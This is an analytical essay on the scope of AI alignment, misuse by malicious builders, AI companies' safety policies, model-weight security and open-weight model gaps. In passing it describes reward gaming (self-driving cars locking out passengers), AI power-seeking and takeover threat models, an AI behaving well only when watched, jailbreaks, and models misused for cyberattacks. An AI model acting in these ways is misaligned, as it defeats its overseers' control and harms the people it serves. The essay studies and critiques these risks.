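The paper therefore limits the problem to what it calls strategic misalignment, in which an AI changes the world during its training to earn a higher reward. In its example, a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. The cars all stop, and when the passengers get out, they lock their doors and drive away at exactly the legal speed, so that no passengers can disturb their driving. The paper proves that a system that learns only from existing data cannot be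 strategic in this sense, because it does not affect the world while it is learning.

They are right that a field needs a boundary, but this does not tell us where to put it. Their argument supports a boundary between strategic behaviour and accidental side effects. They also exclude malicious use, without a separate argument, and it is not obvious that they should. Including it would not make alignment meaningless in the way that including every unforeseen consequence would, since intentional harm is a fairly narrow category. Oddly, their boundary would also count an AI that had learned only from existing texts as safe even if it taught a terrorist how to make a virus.

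### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that alignment researchers have mistaken part of the problem for the whole. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. In Nielsen's view, the main danger is the destructive power that such an AI would provide, and this is just as great if people control the AI perfectly. He first argues that alignment offers no lasting protection, which depends on four premises:

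1. There is some cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity, and superintelligent AI would help people find it.
2. Somebody would be willing to use it.
3. AI that helps such people will spread, even if the leading developers align theirs.
4. Society's other defences will not adapt quickly enough.

Nobody knows whether the first premise is true. Nielsen thinks it probably is, but an acquaintance he greatly respects finds it extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither can prove it. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists had begun work on some of the basic components. In 2024 many of them joined other researchers in publishing a warning, and publicly abandoned the work. It helped that none of them wanted to kill anybody. This example makes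 the first premise more plausible but counts somewhat against the fourth, because the scientists recognised the danger before anyone had built the bacteria.

To support the second premise, Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders wanted to end the world. The cult produced the nerve gas sarin, worked on biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it had hoped. Most groups like this have been even less competent, and Nielsen fears that AI will make them more competent.

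One of Nielsen's two reasons for the third premise is a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues. For a few hundred dollars, they could retrain an open-weight model to be much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. This is good evidence about models that developers publish, but weak evidence about those they keep private and guard well. Nielsen is "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of publishing the most advanced models, partly because outsiders can then test them more thoroughly. That is hard to reconcile with his argument, since publication gives malicious people the cheapest way to get an AI without safeguards.

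His other reason is that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, while safeguards are complicated and people disagree about them. He infers that unrestricted AI is much easier to build than aligned AI. But somebody who wants help with a weapon needs an AI that does what he asks, and getting an AI to pursue even a simple goal reliably is an alignment problem. Simple goals can have strange results, as the self-driving cars illustrate. So even if AI without safeguards is easy to build, one that also obeys its owner may not be.

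Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that society has many other defences, such as screening orders for genetic material, the police and intelligence agencies. He expects these to work well in the short term. He also acknowledges that if someone in 5000 BCE had imagined everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected widespread destruction. Instead, people developed the rule of law and democracy. His disagreement with the optimists is therefore mostly about speed, since those institutions took thousands of years to develop and AI may allow only a few years.

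Nielsen's second argument is more damaging, because it implies that alignment research can make things worse. Companies want AI that behaves well because customers buy it, so research that makes AI behave better also speeds up its development. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano helped develop the method in the 2010s as a step towards alignment. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race between companies to build more powerful AI.

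This is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the method. Other companies might have found another way to make chatbots pleasant a few months later. Christiano considered the objection in a 2023 essay, stood by his reasons for doing the work and was not persuaded that it had done more harm than good. Nielsen does not estimate how much time the world lost, and without at least a rough figure, nobody can tell whether the side effect was large enough for the protective work to do net harm.

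Nielsen distinguishes "solve the alignment problem" from "make ASI safe for humanity", and says that readers who took him to mean nobody should align AI are confusing the two. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms may need to strengthen them to reach the Olympics, but if she trains only her arms, she will become a worse swimmer.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised a better objection. If a single superintelligent AI comes to dominate the world, everything depends on its values, so alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen replies that alignment is still a subsidiary goal and will always have plenty of people working on it. He suspects that alignment research has both brought a single dominant AI closer and made one less likely, and concedes that the issue is "genuinely very complicated".

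Alignment could also matter more than Nielsen allows even if his first premise is false. A rogue AI would not need a cheap doomsday weapon if people had already put it in charge of most of their robots, farms and power stations, because it could stop providing what they need to live.

Nielsen advises working on things the market does not pay for, such as better institutions, since companies will fund alignment anyway. This is persuasive for the kinds of alignment that customers notice. A customer can tell when a chatbot is rude, but not when it behaves well only because it detects signs that someone is watching. Companies have less commercial reason to fix the second problem, so outside researchers could still do a lot of good by working on it, and by Nielsen's own reasoning their work deserves support.

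### Does better alignment help malicious people?

Nielsen is mainly concerned that alignment speeds up AI as a whole. Other critics argue that it makes each AI more useful to people who want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They describe a dilemma:

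- If AGI is misaligned, it will probably try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
- If AGI is aligned, it will do what its operators want, and some of them may want to dominate or kill other people.

The philosopher Simon Friederich made the second point in 2023. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him, people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". Spreading AGI more widely would not remove the danger, because any owner could then try to subjugate everyone else.

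The first half of the dilemma depends on the claim that seeking extreme power would benefit an AI. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a moderate amount of power is often enough, and that trying to disempower humanity also has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to people. They add that some goals have no natural limit. An AI whose goal is to "maximize pleasure" can always use more resources, whereas one whose goal is to "have fun tonight" may soon have all it needs.

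They also consider whether AGI might act on competing habits instead of pursuing a goal. They expect it to plan anyway, because planning is useful for so many tasks, and a system that plans will identify power as useful. They claim only that the danger is credible, and their replies support that claim but do not establish how likely the danger is.

The second half follows almost automatically if alignment means doing what the operator wants, but not if AGI is aligned with people in general, as Russell proposes, because it would then have reason to refuse a malicious operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase the risk of misuse in principle, but they think many current alignment techniques plausibly do.

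Their argument also assumes that malicious people need aligned AI, since they could not carry out a plan with an AI that ignored their wishes. How much alignment they need depends on the plan. Running a dictatorship with AI police would require machines that stayed obedient for years. Getting instructions for a weapon requires only an AI that answers questions, whether or not it shares the questioner's goals. If AI systems are already obedient enough to provide such instructions, further progress in alignment would add little to that danger, but it would add more to the danger of dictatorship.

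Russell fears that malicious people will lose control of their machines, so keeping alignment methods from them may not make anyone safer. A malicious builder such as Dr. Evil might use an obedient AI to conquer the world, but he might destroy the world by accident if the AI didn't obey him. A poorly aligned AI is safer in his hands than an aligned one only if the poorly aligned one is too weak to do much damage once it escapes his control.

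The tradeoff therefore varies with the technique. One way to assess a technique is to ask whether a malicious builder would want to use it himself:

| Technique | Would a malicious builder want it? | What it does to the danger he poses |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI to follow instructions | Yes | Makes his AI more useful to him |
| Detecting when an AI deceives its developer | Yes | Helps him keep control of his AI |
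| Training an AI to refuse harmful requests | No | Hinders him only if he uses someone else's AI |
| Protecting a model against theft | Only for his own model | Stops him from taking a better one |

Shah and colleagues say their research could produce ways "to align models to arbitrary training targets", which regulators could use to make AI follow rules that are hard to state precisely. Those methods would help a malicious builder just as much as a good regulator. By contrast, they propose monitoring against both misuse and misalignment, because a monitor can block a harmful action whether the user or the AI wanted it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise recommend methods that limit the damage an AI can do, along with making AI harder to manipulate and, above all, good governance.

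Developers could also train an AI to put certain principles above its operator's wishes, such as never helping to develop a technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. This would make a company's AI less useful to a malicious customer. But a malicious builder chooses his own AI's principles, so only governance or defences outside his control could stop him. Discussions of "misuse" often group these two threats together, although alignment research can do a lot about malicious customers and very little about malicious builders.

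### Two claims about what alignment achieves

A successful alignment researcher could claim either "This solves misalignment for willing developers" or "This makes the world safe from AI". The first could be true even if a malicious builder exists. The second also requires that willing developers use the method and do not turn their aligned AI against other people, and that everyone else is unable to build a dangerous AI or unable to do much harm with it. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, which safe matches alone can't achieve because it also depends on the buildings and the rest of the surroundings.

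As with Bengio's guardrail, a researcher can coherently leave out malicious builders if she makes only the first claim, but not if she makes the second and has no answer to such builders. Several authors alternate between the two claims.

In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that superintelligent AI might be the last event in human history and promises to explain "how to make sure that it is not". This promise is the second claim, but most of his solution supports the first, as he admits in the final chapter, "Problem Solved?". His remedies for Dr. Evil take up about a page. The book therefore does not fully keep its promise, but a reader who finishes it will know which part is missing.

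Shah and colleagues begin with the risk of harms serious enough "to significantly harm humanity", which sounds like the second claim. They then describe their aim as building AGI that avoids severe harm, which is closer to the first. The common standards they hope for would not close the gap between the two claims, because those standards are meant to keep competition from pushing developers to neglect safety, and a malicious builder would ignore them.

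Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the largest jump, from showing that the overwhelming majority of machine-learning systems in use when they wrote lacked one kind of misalignment to concluding that these systems were "safe". Their other term, "non-strategic", would have been more accurate.

The fact that malicious builders will ignore an alignment method refutes the second claim but doesn't affect the first. Nielsen's argument about speed and the argument that alignment helps malicious people are harder to avoid, because they apply even to a researcher who makes only the first claim. If her method works for every willing developer, that researcher may still owe an answer to the people it puts in more danger from unwilling ones.

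## What AI companies exclude from their safety commitments

Alignment researchers can leave malicious and careless AI builders to somebody else, but the companies that train the most capable AI have to plan around them. Several of these companies publish policies that set out which protections they will add as their AI becomes more dangerous. The companies generally do not promise to stop the most capable thieves from stealing their AI, or to follow the strictest standards if their rivals won't. As a result, a malicious builder might steal a powerful AI, or a careless builder might be the first to train one.

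### How hard it is to stop a thief

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can remove the company's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods of attack, including bribery and stolen passwords, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
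|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

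The last two rows may describe the same state, wanting this particular model more in one case than in the other. A company therefore needs better security as its AI becomes more valuable to governments.

RAND found in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to stop the strongest attackers, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company acting alone therefore could not stop those attackers, though one working with a government might eventually do so. Many of RAND's recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the model weights and giving fewer people access to them, make theft harder for any attacker.

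More recent plans treat the problem as unsolved. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched "moonshot" research projects, meant to find unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. Neither document is a test of anyone's defences, and companies keep the details of their security secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them has come to SL5.

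### Which thieves Anthropic planned to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a security standard for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It called for enough security that criminals would be unlikely to steal such a model and a state could steal one only at significant expense.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) clarified which attackers the ASL-3 standard did and did not cover. It also dropped a commitment to protect less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic said the less capable models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

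In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025), ASL-3 covers activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic excluded them because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

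Anthropic was arguing that theft by a state would not matter much, not that nobody could stop it. That argument is reasonable for a model whose main danger is that it helps amateurs make weapons, since a state can hire experts. The exclusion would also end once tests could no longer rule out the need for a stricter standard. But the argument covers only the state's own use of the model. A state could also pass the weights to a militia, or guard them badly and lose them to somebody else.

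On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security commitments. Version 2.1 of its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes every employee who has access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It calls this "sophisticated insider risk", although it defines the risk by employees' access rather than their skill. The main text still lists employees among the attackers in scope, and the new exclusion appears in a footnote. Eight days after this change, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

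Anthropic said that the weapons threat it had in mind depended on many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that the employees capable of stealing the model were too few to affect the risk significantly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements at the last minute. He also doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not said how many employees had the relevant access, and they might be a large share of its technical staff. If so, the change could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

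Anthropic also overlooks what a thief might do next when it compares theft with jailbreaks. A single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. A company can often fix a jailbreak within days, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Theft may therefore account for much of the danger even if it is less likely than a jailbreak.

When a company loosens a standard a week before the deadline for meeting it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has reassessed the risk or was going to miss the deadline. Anthropic did disclose the revision in its list of changes, and the timing does not prove a bad motive.

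### From a requirement to a recommendation

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic still planned to bring state attackers back into scope. Once its AI could dramatically speed up AI research, the company would have to meet at least a standard called ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states. Anthropic removed that requirement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains a table that lists dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's own plans for dealing with them, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps this layout. The most demanding row concerns AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. For this capability, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stolen weights would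 not help anyone, including teams backed by "top-tier states", cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

That recommendation is in the industry column. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic promises to complete its security research projects, monitor all critical development work and publish risk reports with outside review, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

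Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding state attackers. In 2025 it said that a state would gain little from the model. That is implausible for AI that can automate research, and the company now says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. The exclusion is also harder to notice. Version 2.2 listed the excluded attackers, but readers of the new table have to compare two columns to see what is missing from one.

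Even the industry recommendation may be too weak. SL4 is meant to stop a leading state's ordinary operations, but AI that could change the balance of power might well justify a top-priority operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

It also matters when the most demanding row applies. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is either AI that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If AI made research much faster while other factors slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not consider the second condition met, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but a thief would care about what the model can do, whatever the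 overall pace of progress.

Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is evidence that Anthropic takes theft of the weights seriously, but it doesn't show which attackers the better security will stop.

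### The argument about rivals

Anthropic justifies the rewrite with an argument about collective action. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the overall risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the industry. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

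Anthropic's earlier policies already allowed for reckless rivals. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Since version 3.0, the industry recommendations have not bound Anthropic even when no such event has occurred. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

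Anthropic is right that one company cannot make the whole industry safe. Its claim that restraint could make the world less safe is harder to support. Suppose Anthropic's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' AI has an independent 30% chance. By the two-danger formula, a pause that cut Anthropic's risk to 1% would lower the total risk from 37% to 30.7%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the rivals' risk above 36.4%. This could happen if Anthropic's research and example prevent many accidents elsewhere, but the policy includes no estimate of that effect. Gan's model of racing companies also suggests that one company's restraint helps, though much less than a common rule would.

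Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence also weakens the claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers and others copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He adds that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so a company that slowed down would not lose all its influence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race.

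The argument is also a better excuse for not pausing than for weak security. Better protection of the weights costs money and may slow researchers down, but it does not require a company to pause. That protection would achieve a great deal if Anthropic's model was the best available, though little if a thief could take an equally good model from a less careful rival.

Any developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for the others, nobody is bound. Anthropic tries to avoid this with conditional promises:

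- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only as long as its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay development until it does.

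The first promise will seldom apply, because leading American companies, according to Amodei, "are rarely more than a few months apart". The second requires knowing about every competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise's conditions are met. Usually, several companies are close together and none knows how careful the others are, so neither promise applies.

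Anthropic limits how it can use its rivals as an excuse. If it thinks AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because others would pose that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison of its own risk with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic must get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. These rules make it harder to impose a large risk while describing it as a small addition, though they do not reduce the danger directly.

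### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

OpenAI addressed the same problem in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

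OpenAI's safeguards stay in place when it does not know what its rivals are doing. This reverses Anthropic's burden of proof, because Anthropic's industry recommendations do not bind it until it knows enough about its rivals. OpenAI's rule also has a weakness, since being slightly more careful than a reckless developer is not a high standard.

Google DeepMind anticipated part of Anthropic's argument a year before the rewrite. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This reasoning fits theft well, since thieves can choose the easiest target. But if every company makes its protections depend on what the others do, one company still has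 to adopt them first.

### Developers who refuse

Companies would not need these clauses if every developer had to follow the same rules. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would extend beyond their own company.

Amodei had already divided the work into three steps in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He warned that some such agreements raise legal difficulties and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

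His November essay outlines an American law that would impose much of this on every leading company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. A company with a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models.

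An American developer that refused would be breaking the law. This proposal gives the excluded problem to Congress, which has the power to solve it because, unlike Anthropic, it can bind such a rival.

The law would not bind developers in China. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chip controls.

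America's lead over China in AI may be too small for the caution Amodei wants. He says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would probably use up the whole lead, unless chip controls lengthened that lead or China slowed down too.

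Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

They estimate that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The model behind these estimates is uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the lead is long enough for the waiting period but too short for the slowdown that either Amodei or Lifland thinks would make a large difference.

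In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting AI's capabilities relative to people's, as a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Such an agreement binds only those who join. Companies that fear the same disaster have a reason to sign, as in other weakest-link problems. But a developer that refused could overtake the others while they waited at a limit, and the further ahead it got, the more tempted they would be to leave the agreement. OpenAI writes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which is a reason to expect refusals.

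A state might also secretly train a dangerous model. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic concedes that the most dangerous model "may be one that is trained in secret" for China's army and security ministry. Its main answer, in an essay on what AI competition might look like in 2028, is to preserve the democracies' lead in computing power, which it credits to American and allied innovation and to export controls. A chip shortage would slow a secret project but would not make it safe.

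Diplomacy between the US and China on AI has only begun. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the two governments use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Neither a hotline nor guidelines would stop a developer that refused to cooperate.

| What companies exclude | Reason given | Named alternative |
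|---|---|---|
| States that target Anthropic, under ASL-3 | They would gain little from the model | A stricter standard for more dangerous models, which the 2026 rewrite removed |
| Employees who can reach the weights, from May 2025 | Few could steal them, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse | Better protection at higher security levels |
| States seeking AI that can automate research, from February 2026 | One company cannot guarantee safety at this level | Security research and industry-wide standards |
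| Rivals without strong safeguards | A company that paused alone might make the world less safe | Regulation, outside review and conditional promises |
| Foreign developers who refuse limits | A pause might let authoritarian states build AI first | Chip controls and international agreements |

Staying ahead of authoritarian states does little good if their spies can copy the leading model, and the further ahead American companies get, the more there is to steal. Anthropic acknowledges in its recommendations that an agreement would make security easier, since developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Without an agreement, Amodei's case against a pause depends partly on keeping out attackers that Anthropic does not promise to stop.

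## How large the threat from malicious AI builders is, and what could reach it

A company can more easily justify leaving malicious builders out of its safety plan if few of them could do much damage, or if somebody else can stop them. Most malicious builders would not need to steal a leading company's model, because they can download one that is only a few months behind.

### How good the free models are

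*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights a month earlier, and the gap will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

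Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about four months for September. The gap seems a little longer in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

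These two estimates are closer than they look, because AISI counts the months from the matching closed model to the open model's release, while Mantell and Stewart count to the date of their comparison. The top open model in their ranking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. Zhipu released it in August, so it was four or five months behind at release.

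Averages also hide differences between tasks. Lawfare, a national-security publication, cites an evaluation in which an earlier Kimi model competed well with the best closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. All these comparisons use publicly available models. Companies may have had better ones in private, as Raschka points out, so the gap is probably larger than the comparisons show.

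Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may help explain why the gap is so short. Many developers use it to make smaller models from their own larger ones, but using it on a rival's model without permission is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

If companies can catch up with rivals by copying their models, keeping weights secret protects less than it seems to, because every answer a model gives exposes some of its abilities to copying. Such copying does not make a company a malicious builder.

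### What it costs to train one

Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more than downloading one. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, put the cost of training at tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Such projections are rough at best, because the leading companies rarely publish what their latest models cost.

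Matching an older model gets cheaper, however, because chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train today will cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four, even if computing gets no cheaper.

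Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, reportedly had assets worth several hundred million dollars, enough to cover the last of those sums but not the first. The cult would still have needed the chips and people who knew how to use them. A four-year-old model might also be less dangerous than when it was new, because defenders would have had time to prepare for what it can do.

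### What attackers have done so far

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use software, originally written for security testers, that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. They run it on cheap open models, or on closed models through illegal resellers. One of these programs was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

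The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than those of human hackers, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future software may be harder to spot. The agency says that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Attackers use both open models and resold access to closed ones, so we cannot tell from the rise how much of the harm comes from publishing weights. Closed models are misused too. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude for 80–90% of the work in each operation, with people intervening at only four to six points. Anthropic could report this misuse because it can monitor its own models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid that monitoring, so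 company reports probably understate what these attackers do.

### Using a dangerous model and building one

In all these attacks, people used models that somebody else had trained. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt existing models.

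Some malicious people have tried to adapt models for harm, with modest results. In 2023 criminals advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, which its maker had reportedly adapted from an open model. The same year, an anonymous user instructed ChaosGPT, a program running on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted messages on Twitter. The user may have been joking, but the episode suggests that limited ability protects people more reliably than any lack of people willing to try.

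A company therefore cannot leave harmful use of existing models out of its safety strategy on the ground that it is unlikely. The main reason to think that someone is unlikely to deliberately build a dangerous frontier model is the money and skill it would take. Reports of attacks are weak evidence either way, because a state with such a project would keep it secret and might not use the model for years.

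### When the worst actor is a state

Discussions of malicious builders usually feature terrorists, but states have far more money and skill. Ngo (2024) used biological weapons as an example in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. People worry that terrorists will make them with open models, he said, but military programmes have probably produced most of the worst ones. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, while the Soviet Union's secret programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued for years after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

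This can reverse the argument about open models. A hostile state will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so restricting publication may mostly deprive defenders. Ngo said only that the conclusion "might" flip. That caution is sensible because small groups are a threat too, and a policy that helps defend against either states or small groups may benefit the other.

Ngo also proposed that planners stop separating misuse from misalignment and instead consider "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders have to monitor and contain such a group in much the same way whether people or AI systems are in charge. The idea would cover many of the malicious developers that definitions of alignment leave out. But it would not obviously cover a group that wants to kill people and has no interest in power, and governments will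 disagree about which of them are seeking power illegitimately.

### The bad principal problem

Guest and colleagues call the worry that alignment helps malicious people the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation whose wishes an AI is meant to follow. They add that better alignment makes a malicious principal more willing to use his AI, because the AI is less likely to cause an accident that harms him.

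The researchers therefore propose remedies outside the AI itself. Governments could stop malicious people from training powerful models or obtaining the weights of existing ones, punish misuse, and strengthen society against it. In 2023 the researchers considered it more important to keep existing weights out of malicious hands than to stop malicious people from training new models, because so few people could afford to train a powerful one.

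### Limits on chips and rented computing

Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can therefore control who gets them more easily than they can control ideas or software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

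Controls on shipping chips to China left a gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the two main changes:

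- Advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Some American-owned buyers are exempt.

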